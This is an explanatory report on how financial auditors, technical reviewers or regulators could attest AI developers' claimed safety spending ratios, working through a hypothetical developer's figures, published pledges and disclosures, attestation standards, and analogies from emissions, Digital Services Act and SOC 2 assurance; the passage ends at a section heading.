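# Who could attest that AI safety spending is real: auditor competence, independence, liability and oversight

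## What an attestation of AI safety spending would have to establish

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend billions of dollars a year on research. Much of the money buys compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run the models. Some of the research aims to make models more capable, and some, known as AI safety research, aims to make them less likely to cause harm, for instance by studying whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Several proposals would require developers to devote a minimum share of their budget or compute to safety. This share, the safety spending ratio, is spending on AI safety divided by a wider total, such as all research and development spending or all compute used.

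If a developer says that it spent a fifth of its research budget on safety last year, the public cannot check the claim because it has no access to the invoices, project lists or records of which jobs ran on which chips. Somebody would have to inspect them and report back. That could be a financial auditor (a licensed accountant or accounting firm working under professional standards), a technical auditor (an outside reviewer qualified by expertise in machine learning and AI safety) or an examiner (a government employee with legal power to inspect a firm's records and staff). Very little writing exists on how any of them would check safety spending, so much of the evidence has to come from audits of other things, especially company accounts.

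### Four claims inside one percentage

A hypothetical company, Developer D, reports that it spent $2.0 billion of its $10 billion research budget on safety, or 20 percent. The reported safety total consists of $0.3 billion for staff, $1.5 billion for compute and $0.2 billion in grants to outside researchers. To accept the 20 percent, a reader has to accept that D really used the money and compute, that the work meets the definition of safety, that D divided shared costs fairly, and that the $10 billion includes all its research spending.

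The claim about use is easiest to check for the grants, because the money left D's bank account and the recipients can confirm the amounts. A reviewer can trace the 0.3 billion for staff to payroll, but would then need team lists or timesheets to learn what those people worked on. Compute makes up three quarters of the total and is the least well documented. A developer usually rents or leases chips in large blocks, and the bill shows the size and price of the block. Only D's internal logs show what ran on the chips, and D's own engineers, or software they wrote, labeled each job with a project.

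In D's case, the definition of safety affects the ratio more than anything else. Of the 1.5 billion of compute, 0.6 billion went to overlapping work, meaning research or computing that makes a model safer and also more capable or easier to sell. For example, training a model to follow instructions closely makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and customers will pay for that. Counting overlapping work in full puts D at 20 percent. Counting half of it gives D 1.7 billion and 17 percent, and leaving it out gives D 1.4 billion and 14 percent. D could honestly report any of these figures from the same logs.

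Shared costs call for a different kind of judgement, because safety and capability teams use the same chips, storage and engineers, and D has to decide how much to charge each team. If D charged its safety teams a fifth more than the true cost of chip time and charged everyone else correspondingly less, correcting the rate would reduce the 1.5 billion to 1.25 billion, leave the research total at 10 billion, and lower the ratio to 17.5 percent. D also has to decide whose budget covers idle chips, and how to divide the cost of a large model that one team trains and safety researchers later study.

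The attestation would also have to cover total research spending, because a developer can raise its ratio by understating that total without changing its safety work. If D booked a further 1 billion of model development as a product cost, the true research total would be 11 billion and the ratio 18.2 percent, or 12.7 percent without the overlapping work. A reviewer who examined only the safety teams would miss this, because the evidence is in the accounts of other teams.

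### What an attestor does, and how sure one can be

Accountants call this kind of job an attestation engagement. An independent practitioner tests someone else's statement and reports whether it is fairly stated against set criteria. Here D makes the statement, and a regulator or the public relies on the report. The criteria are the written definition of what counts as safety spending. American attestation standards, which accountants wrote for statements on any subject and without AI in mind, call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and available to the report's readers.

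The attested ratio depends heavily on who writes those criteria. If D writes them and counts overlapping work in full, a scrupulous practitioner can find no error and sign off on 20 percent. If the criteria exclude overlapping work, the same practitioner looking at the same records would have to object to anything above 14 percent. A clean report would mean that D spent the money as described, not that the research was any good.

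Practitioners look for errors above a threshold called materiality, the size of error that would matter to the people relying on the report. With a legal minimum, that size depends on how close the developer is to the minimum. If the law required 15 percent, D could lose 0.5 billion of its reported safety spending and still comply, so an error of 50 million would matter little. If the law required 19.5 percent, the same error would use up D's whole margin, although it is only half of one percent of the research budget. The 0.6 billion of overlapping work exceeds D's margin even at 15 percent, so the practitioner would have to settle the definition early.

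The confidence a report gives depends on the level of work the parties order. Reasonable assurance is the high but not absolute confidence given by a full examination or audit. For D, the practitioner would sample jobs from the compute logs, trace them to project documents, interview the researchers, test how D assigns its labels, and then give an opinion on whether the 20 percent figure is fairly stated. Limited assurance is the lower confidence given by a review, which rests mostly on enquiries and on checking whether the figures are consistent. A review usually concludes that "nothing came to our attention", which means only that the reviewer found no problem in those limited checks.

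In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties draw up a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion. For D, one check might be to pick 200 jobs labeled as safety and count how many have a written project description dated before the job ran. If the count were 187, the practitioner would report it and leave the reader to decide whether it is good enough. This approach is attractive while nobody agrees on what safety spending is, because the practitioner doesn't have to decide. It fits badly with a legal minimum, though, because a regulator judging whether D complied needs a conclusion about the ratio and would have to draw it alone.

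### The pledges and proposals that raise the question

In the best-known promise of this kind, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to keeping systems much smarter than people aligned with human intentions. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team set up to do this work had never come near that share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then the team had broken up, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had said publicly on leaving that it had struggled to get compute.

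An attestor would have had trouble with the pledge from the start. Its base was compute "secured", which could include contracted capacity that was not yet running. It ran over four years without a published schedule, so a team could receive almost nothing for three years while the company remained, on paper, free to catch up. A fifth of the compute a developer has secured can also be very different from a fifth of what it uses in a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at 900.9 billion dollars. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about 9 billion.

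Outside the industry, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors also called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Including "ethical use" makes the definition much broader. Work on biased outputs or privacy might count under it but not under a narrower rule aimed at catastrophic risk.

The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI development. It responds to an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. One of the proposal's options would require companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on serving outside customers and on safety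 research, for example 70 percent and 25 percent. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Outside auditors with extensive internal access would check the allocations.

The proposal tries to avoid having to define safety research. The group expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and it doubts that a regulator, who knows far less than the company does, could separate the two. Auditors would instead check whether the work was published. By default, companies would have to publish the results and code from all work done on the safety compute, with exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company that put capability research into the safety allocation would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Under this rule, D's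 0.6 billion of overlapping work would count in full if D published it, and an attestor could check that without deciding what counts as safety.

Requiring publication may lead researchers to stop doing the most relevant work. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company would hesitate to run safety experiments on its newest production code if the code then had to be published. It would let safety researchers ask the auditors for more redaction case by case, which reintroduces some judgement. It also describes an alternative it considers competitive, in which the safety allocation is unpublished and auditors verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. This would be much harder for the auditors. Even when modelling the published version, the group assumes that the 25 percent of compute spent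 on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research. The scenario leaves only 5 percent for capability research itself, so the spillover doubles the effective compute for capabilities.

Some proposals don't set a number. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued in August 2026 that the government should first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Policy would then give companies that crossed a threshold incentives to shift resources from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further research safer. Someone would still have to confirm where the resources went.

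*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, considers how difficult enforcement would be. It cites earlier work according to which compute is fairly easy to observe: outsiders can detect and count it, monitoring on chips can verify rules about large training runs, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. For D's claim, technology may help establish whether the chips ran, roughly what sort of task they ran, and whether the total is complete. It helps much less with the definition.

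Gan also roughly estimates how much it would help a regulator to know how far safety work spills over into capability. In his model, a regulator fixes the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers before learning how safety research works, and he tries thirteen possible versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. In the three where it does, the shortfall is much larger. At the paper's baseline budget, and if customers can use all the compute freed once capability research ends, learning whether such spillover exists would cut the worst shortfall from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is merely unproductive would not reduce it.

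The model behind those figures assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is a scenario taken from risk judgements and not an estimate. It also assumes that the regulator learns the truth at no cost and without error, which no auditor could promise. Spillover arises in the model because genuine safety work also speeds up capabilities, and nobody mislabels anything. The result still bears on D, because it means that the overlapping 0.6 billion is the part of the report a regulator would most want someone to examine.

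### What one developer has disclosed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the closest real example of Developer D. In September 2026 it published the share of its compute that goes to safety. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the share at about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. The safety work counted includes alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

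Anthropic counted overlapping work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, and calls its compute figures conservative for that reason. If all of D's overlapping work were evenly balanced, the same rule would put D at 14 percent. However, someone still has to judge whether a given project is evenly balanced or leans towards safety, and at Anthropic an employee makes that judgment. A single week is also a short sample, since one large training run starting or finishing could change the total compute that safety work is measured against. Anthropic also cautions, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A ratio in compute may therefore make a developer look less committed to safety than a ratio in dollars, which would also include researchers' pay.

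Set beside the pledges and proposals, the 6 percent shows how little such numbers have in common.

| Source | Share | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20 percent over four years | Compute secured up to the pledge | Work on aligning superintelligent systems |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use |
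| AI Futures Project | 25 percent, starting near 5 | All the company's compute | Published safety research, or compute donated to safety nonprofits |
| Anthropic's July 2026 sample, per Soni | 6 percent | Compute for AI research in one week | Safety work, without evenly balanced projects |

A developer's safety share depends heavily on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute. Gan starts from a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into customers. Safety's 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent of research compute. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts 25 percent of all compute into safety, 5 percent into capability research and 70 percent into uses outside research. Safety would then take 83 percent of research compute, which makes the 25 percent far more demanding than the one third that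 Bengio's group asked for.

Dollar figures come from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed the required prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on an earlier draft, reported that compute and infrastructure made up 7.33 billion dollars of the company's 12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025. In the first half of 2026, compute alone cost 8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took 2.38 billion of that, or at most 27 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to 640 million, and that training, research and internal use took at least 5.93 billion.

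These accounts would help with part of D's problem. An attestor could start from an audited research total instead of a number in a blog post, which would leave less room to shrink the denominator. There would still be disputes over what counts as research. The total is about 6.6 billion if it includes free access and internal use of Claude, and 5.9 billion without free access. Excluding internal use as well would lower it further, but the amount can't be determined from the published split.

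The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported in September that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. The prospectus did state that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. The breakdown that Tom's Hardware took from the public filing has no safety line either. Multiplying 5.93 billion dollars by 6 percent, which gives about 360 million dollars for half a year, would be a poor estimate of safety spending. It would extend one July week to six months, apply a share of research compute to a sum that includes internal use, and assume that an hour of chip time costs the same for every team.

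That last assumption matters because of how Anthropic organises its chips. The prospectus, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic divides among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. The pool mixes chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware notes that the filing does not disclose how the company decides the split. Pooling makes business sense because the same chips can serve customers at one time and run experiments at another, but it means that no invoice covers safety research alone. An attestor would have to check a share of a common bill, and the size of that share depends on internal logs and a formula that Anthropic chose.

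An auditor's report in an American prospectus covers the annual financial statements and their notes, and half-year figures ordinarily carry no audit opinion. The statements sort costs by business function, such as cost of revenue, research and development, or sales and marketing, so an auditor who finds them fair has formed a view on total research spending but not on how much of it went to safety. The SEC does not vouch for safety spending either. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that neither the commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, although false statements in it would expose the company to legal liability.

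Whether a company might want to overstate or understate its safety spending also depends on who will read the figure. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry, judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Investors may see such costs as money that earns nothing. A legal minimum would instead reward a company for classifying as many projects as possible as safety work. An attestor of D's ratio would therefore mainly have to watch for overstatement, and would be wise to ask why D described its safety spending differently to shareholders.

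No law appears to impose such a minimum yet. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not set a share of spending for safety. The AI Futures Project calls its proposed percentages tentative. No outside practitioner seems to have attested a developer's safety spending ratio at any of the three levels of work. The closest thing is a plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 6 percent figure, to embed independent evaluators from several organisations. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the compute split. Monitoring could mean anything from reading a dashboard to testing whether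 the underlying compute jobs are labelled correctly, and only that testing would come close to an attestation.

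## The case for financial auditors

Accountants already check other numbers in roughly the way that D's 20 percent needs to be checked. Each year licensed firms examine company records that outsiders never see and publish opinions that investors and lenders rely on. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the attestation standards for US accountants, wants the profession to play the same part in AI. It made the argument with CPA Canada in a 2025 paper, *Closing the AI trust gap*. According to Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*, the two bodies believe that accountants' standards and long experience of assurance work put them in a unique position to build trust in AI systems. The paper is about whether AI systems are reliable, secure and fair, so applying its argument to a developer's spending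 goes beyond what it covers.

### What accountants would bring

A US accountant needs a licence from a state board to sign an attestation report, and the board can take it away, whereas anyone can sell an "AI audit" without a licence. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the AICPA and CPA Canada point out that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also describe their services as AI assurance, but may not follow the standards that bind accountants. If D hired such a firm, readers would have to find out how it worked before deciding how far to trust its report.

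Accounting firms also have to let others check their work. Under the AICPA's peer review programme, an outside reviewer examines a firm's quality procedures and a sample of its engagements, normally every three years. AICPA (2026) lists corrective actions for firms that fall short and the grounds on which the AICPA can drop or terminate a firm's enrolment. Peer review would probably be the main outside check on an attestation of D's ratio, because the PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and would not normally inspect a report on safety spending unless the law made the report part of a company's securities filings.

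The firm that audits D's accounts already traces D's payroll, leases and bills from chip suppliers. It would start with much of the evidence for the denominator and would know which managers decide how to charge shared costs. A firm new to D would need months to learn the same things.

Accountants are used to writing for people who did not hire them and cannot ask them questions. Their professional standards prescribe what a report must contain, so a reader can tell a full examination from a review without knowing the firm. The standards also require them to define the period a report covers. This is difficult for AI systems, which can change after testing, and the AICPA and CPA Canada suggest covering a span such as six months or a year. Spending is easier to cover because it accumulates over a year and stays in the records.

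Accounting firms have begun to sell assurance work on AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* describes formal attestation of AI systems against defined standards, and Deloitte (2026) announced in August that it would combine advice and assurance on clients' AI controls. In October, according to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*, the accounting firm Kaufman Rossin examined the accuracy, stability and decision records of AI agents that check bank customers for financial crime. Most of these accounts come from the firms themselves, and none of the firms claims to have measured how much of a developer's research was safety work.

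Accountants accept that they need other people's knowledge. Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance at EY, says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that an auditor and an IT professional should assess risks together, which he calls a "two-in-the-box mentality". The magazine, which the AICPA publishes, adds that licensing obliges accountants to have the relevant expertise on their teams, and that for AI this includes understanding computer code.

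The AICPA and CPA Canada also acknowledge that the lack of agreed criteria is one of the main obstacles to assurance over AI, because without them each reader can interpret the conclusion differently. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, raised the same problem in the *Journal of Accountancy*: "What's the definition against which we're testing things?" In D's case, the choice of definition changes the ratio by six points.

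### The rules they would work under

Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the layers of the AICPA's attestation standards, which carry the prefix AT-C. AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. A standard from the 200 series then sets the level of work, with AT-C 205 for an examination, AT-C 210 for a review and AT-C 215 for agreed-upon procedures. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects, such as compliance with laws. No section deals with AI or safety spending, so an examination of D's ratio would rely on AT-C 105 and 205, which can be applied to any subject because they contain few subject-specific rules.

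Under AT-C 105, an accountant should turn down an engagement that lacks suitable criteria. Objective criteria are free from bias. Measurable criteria allow reasonably consistent measurement, so two competent people applying them to the same records should reach similar answers. Complete criteria omit nothing that could change the decisions of people relying on the result. Suppose D defined safety spending as "research that contributes to safer models". Almost any research could qualify, so two practitioners' totals might differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. That definition would not be measurable, and it probably would not be objective either, because D would benefit from its vagueness.

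The test gives an accountant grounds to refuse a bad definition but does not supply a good one. The AICPA and CPA Canada suggest that, where no accepted criteria exist, the company or whoever hires the accountant could select them. That may be good enough for a voluntary report, but with a legal minimum it would let D choose the rule that decides whether it has complied. AT-C 105 offers a better route, because accountants ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a body of experts developed them through a public process that included comment on a draft. A regulator could write its definition that way, but if it still chose vague words, the accountant would have to deal with them during the work.

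ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts, sets much the same test. It requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and an engagement that has a rational purpose. A report that covered D's safety teams and ignored the research total might fail the rational purpose requirement. Unlike the American standards, ISAE 3000 can be used by people who are not accountants if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

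Both sets of rules require competence in the subject as well as in auditing. Under AT-C 105, the partner in charge must be satisfied that the team and any outside specialists together know enough to do the work. A partner on D's examination could therefore rely on a team member or specialist who knows how to train a model, but would need to understand enough to challenge that person.

AT-C 205 sets out how to use such a specialist. The accountant first considers whether the specialist is competent and objective, which for D would rule out a researcher hoping for a job there, and then agrees in writing what the specialist will do. The accountant must also assess the specialist's findings, including the assumptions, methods and data behind them. The accountant keeps sole responsibility for the opinion, and a clean report under AT-C 205 must not mention the specialist. ISAE 3000 allows a mention,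 provided that the wording does not suggest shared responsibility. The American rule stops an accountant from shifting responsibility to an expert, but it also means that a reader of D's clean report would never learn who decided that 0.6 billion dollars of overlapping work was safety work, or how close the decision was.

The lower levels of service, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, have limits that a lawmaker would need to know about. AT-C 210 does not allow a review of whether a company has complied with a law, so under a statutory minimum an accountant could review D's ratio but could not give limited assurance that D had obeyed the statute. Accounting firms already sell agreed-upon procedures for AI. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* presents them as a way to answer customers' questions about accuracy, governance and bias that ordinary security reports don't cover. These procedures work only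 where the parties can describe each check precisely enough for anyone to repeat it, so they can't be used to decide whether a job was really safety research.

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is rewriting these rules. It published a main draft on 26 February 2026, covering AT-C 105, 205 and 210 and adding new sections on sustainability reports, and a draft of matching changes to other sections on 25 March. Comments closed on 30 June. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), a compliance vendor's article, counts 23 responses and reports that the board discussed them in August but had issued no final standard by 22 August. GAO (2026), the audit agency of the US Congress, was one of the respondents. In March, WICPA's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected year of adoption. The drafts would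 apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, so a safety spending law passed soon would rely on the current rules for its first years unless firms adopted the new ones early.

Under the draft standards described in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, accountants doing an examination would have to assess risk in finer detail. For many subjects, they would have to consider matters such as existence, completeness, allocation and classification separately. These closely match the four claims inside D's percentage, so it would be harder for an accountant to test the payroll thoroughly while taking the job labels on trust. The draft would also strengthen the procedures for suspected fraud. Accountants doing a review, however, would still not need to obtain evidence that the underlying information is accurate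 and complete, so a review of D's ratio could rest on compute logs that nobody outside D had tested.

### Examining Developer D

Suppose a regulator has defined safety spending, and D has signed a statement that it spent $2.0 billion on safety, or 20 percent of its research budget. An accounting firm has agreed to examine the statement under AT-C 205. D and the figures that follow are invented, but the procedures are ordinary.

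The firm sets materiality first. Auditors of company accounts often start from 5 percent of a key figure. The attestation standards prescribe no percentage, and nobody has settled one for safety spending, but 5 percent of 2.0 billion dollars is 100 million dollars, or one percentage point of the ratio. That threshold is sensible if the legal minimum is 15 percent, but if the minimum is 19.5 percent, the firm would have to lower the threshold and test more.

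Next the firm checks staff costs, which D reports as 0.3 billion dollars for 600 people, an average of 500,000 each. It agrees the total to payroll, picks 60 people, and compares their timesheets with team lists, code records and the projects their managers discussed in performance reviews. Six of the 60 spent half their time on product features. That is equivalent to three full salaries in 60, or 5 percent, so the firm projects an error of 15 million over the whole payroll. It also writes to the recipients of the 0.2 billion in grants. They confirm the amounts, but 20 million of the total was credits to use D's own models, which D valued at retail prices, twice what they cost to provide. This adds 10 million of error.

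Compute needs a different sort of sampling, because a few large jobs can cost more than thousands of small ones. The firm picks 45 of the 1.5 billion dollars at random and looks up the job that each one paid for, so larger jobs are more likely to be selected. If 100 million of those dollars had gone on jobs that were not safety work, one dollar in 15 would be wrong, and the chance that all 45 picks missed the wrong ones would be (14/15)^45, or about 4.5 percent. So 45 clean results would give roughly 95 percent confidence that less than 100 million went on other work. For each pick, the firm checks that the job ran, that its label matches a project description written beforehand, and that nobody changed the label afterwards. It also checks that the total chip-hours in the logs match the suppliers' bills, to make sure the logs cover everything D paid for.

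The firm then recalculates the hourly price D charges its teams for chips. D uses a single average price, but its safety teams often run on older, cheaper chips, and charging them the true cost would take another 20 million off the claim. The same calculation would also catch the 250 million error from overcharging the safety teams by a fifth, an error two and a half times materiality. The firm would finish the accounting work by comparing the 10 billion research total with D's audited accounts and searching the product budgets for misplaced model development. Finding 1 billion there would lower the ratio as much as losing about 180 million of safety spending.

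So far the errors total 45 million dollars, less than half of materiality, and the corrected ratio is about 19.6 percent. The errors would not matter if the minimum were 15 percent. If it were 19.5 percent, D would pass by only a few million dollars, and 45 sampled dollars could not show with any confidence whether it had met the minimum.

However, about 18 of the 45 sampled dollars will have paid for overlapping work, which makes up $0.6 billion of the $1.5 billion. The accountant can confirm that these jobs ran and that D described them honestly. The firm brings in a machine-learning specialist who can understand the experiments to decide whether they count as safety spending. The regulator's definition determines how much the audit depends on the specialist's judgment. The table excludes the $45 million of smaller errors.

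| Rule for overlapping work | Safety total, billion dollars | Overstatement in D's claim, billion dollars | Multiple of materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count half of it | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Count none of it | 1.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Count jobs whose main purpose is safety, by a generous specialist | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Count jobs whose main purpose is safety, by a strict specialist | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

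If the rule excludes overlapping work, D's statement is wrong by six times materiality, and the firm would have to say so unless D corrected it. D probably would, since companies usually prefer a lower number with a clean report. Even with a rule this simple, the specialist would still have to identify the overlapping jobs, but that is a fairly narrow question.

The main-purpose rule causes the most trouble, and a legislature might well write it. Two competent specialists have read the same projects and differ by $200 million, twice the error the firm has promised to catch. Neither has made a mistake. The accountant can ask about their reasoning and reject an obviously poor argument, but has no independent basis for choosing between them. If the firm can't gather enough evidence to settle the question, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. It could also conclude that it should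 never have accepted criteria that competent people apply so differently.

Accountants regularly give opinions on figures that depend on judgement, such as a bank's future losses on its loans, and international auditing guidance accepts that the range of reasonable estimates can be several times materiality. The auditor tests how the company made its estimate and insists that the notes explain the uncertainty. D could do something similar by reporting 14 percent without the overlapping work and 20 percent with it, and describing the projects in between. An accountant could examine both numbers, and a regulator could decide which one to use. But bank losses eventually happen, so a run of bad estimates becomes visible within a few years, whereas no later event will show whether a project's main purpose was safety.

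### Engineers on the team: greenhouse-gas assurance

Accountants have met something like D's problem in greenhouse-gas reporting. Most figures in a company's emissions statement are calculated by multiplying a recorded quantity by a conversion factor. For example, a haulage company that burns 10 million litres of diesel, at about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide a litre, emits about 27,000 tonnes. An accountant can trace the litres to invoices, but an engineer is needed to judge whether the factor suits the fuel or whether a meter on a factory chimney reads correctly.

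ISAE 3410, the international standard written for these statements in 2012, deals with this by requiring competence in both fields. The partner must know enough about emissions to accept responsibility for the conclusion, and the team and its outside experts must together know how to measure and report emissions. The standard's guidance describes mixed teams of accountants and engineers or scientists who plan the work together. The assurance report must also warn readers that measured emissions are uncertain because the science behind the conversion factors is incomplete. A broader sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, replaces it for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

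Mixed teams are therefore workable, and the market for them is large. The Center for Audit Quality, a US body affiliated with the AICPA, found that 73 percent of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023 had obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Much of that assurance is limited, and many American companies buy it from engineering or consulting firms. However, the Journal of Accountancy later reported that more large companies used audit firms for their 2024 data.

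The emissions teams work from published standards that D's examiners would lack. Before most companies sought assurance, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules first published in 2001, had set out which emissions a company should count, and government agencies had published factors for converting quantities such as litres of diesel into emissions. An engineer on the team checks whether the company chose the right factor from a table. D's records of chip-hours may be as good as a company's records of diesel, but no table gives the share of an instruction-following experiment that counts as safety. The specialist on D's examination would have to come up with that share as well as check it.

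The European Union's carbon market also suggests that people other than accountants can do this kind of work. Factories and power stations there must have their annual emissions verified to reasonable assurance, and the verifier needs accreditation for the relevant industry, not an accounting licence. Engineering and certification bodies do much of the verification. The regulation sets the materiality threshold at 5 percent of reported emissions for most sites and 2 percent for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. A safety spending law could also set a materiality threshold, whoever did the attesting, and could tighten it for developers close to the spending minimum.

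### Vague duties: the Digital Services Act audits

European platform regulation comes closer to D's situation, because outsiders check large technology companies against loosely worded legal duties. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must have expertise in risk management and technical competence. They don't have to be accountants, but large accounting firms won most of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X used the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist in AI auditing.

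The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance. The auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first reports, which the platforms published from late 2024, auditors passed the companies on most duties and failed them on some. This counts in the accountants' favour, because they publicly reported that paying clients had broken the law. It helped that many of the duties are concrete. An auditor can test whether a platform has a working contact point, or whether its advertising archive contains the fields the law lists, much as it would test a payroll.

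Audits of the vaguer duties went less well. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", including effects on civic debate and public health, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. Where the law left such terms open, auditors often measured a platform against the platform's own interpretation. Critics complained that auditors looked harder at whether a process existed than at whether it reduced any risk. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme under a 2012 US settlement drew a similar complaint, that they relied on the company's own assertions. In several of the European reports, the auditors also gave no conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, where an outside view would have been most useful.

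The law professors and ethicists Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the Act passed, that a few platforms buying from a few audit firms could capture their auditors. Payment by the platforms may explain some of the auditors' caution. The wording of the law seems to explain more, because the same firms recorded failures where the duty was clear. If a safety spending law left "safety" as open as "systemic risk", an accountant would probably test D's logs thoroughly and then accept D's definition of the word.

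### Security reports on a template

Accountants have a less flattering record on SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which they produce for technology companies. In these reports, an accountant gives an opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles for others. Business customers often demand one before they sign a contract. The reports matter for D because accountants produce them under AT-C 105 and 205, the standards that would govern an examination of D's ratio, and the same peer review programme checks them.

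The problem comes from fast, cheap reports. Software vendors now sell platforms that collect a company's security evidence automatically, and some introduce their customers to accounting firms. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* raises the possibility of a few firms with few examiners signing off on large numbers of cheap reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance specialist Schellman and a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said of such firms, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". He competes with those firms, but the AICPA shares his concern.

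The worst allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, anonymous former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports connected with the company were nearly identical and that Delve had fabricated audit reports for hundreds of clients. Infinity Compliance reports that a Delve co-founder called the allegations falsified, and that the company says it has "never signed an audit report" because it only connects customers with independent auditors. The claims remain unproven. If they are true, the reports carried the signatures of licensed or supposedly licensed accountants for work that no accountant had really done.

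The AICPA responded in May 2026 with new instructions to peer reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who looks at a single SOC 2 file will often miss the problem, because one templated report can look adequate. Reviewers should instead ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timetables are plausible. If they see signs of risk, they should pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical, the firm has not followed the standards, and it may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of peer reviews at firms with SOC 2 practices, and subject experts already check some of the reviewers' conclusions. The AICPA has separately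 proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January.

These are sensible steps, although they came after template reports had become common, and the AICPA has published no results yet. D is unlikely to get a template report, because only a handful of developers would need attestations and any firm that took one on would expect journalists and regulators to read it. The more likely similarity is in the evidence. A careless SOC 2 examiner accepts what the client's compliance platform has collected, and D's accountant would similarly depend on scheduling software that D's own engineers wrote and that labels every job. Reviewers who compare files would not catch this mistake, because each developer would have different software and each report would look tailored to its client.

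### Accountants and AI testers together

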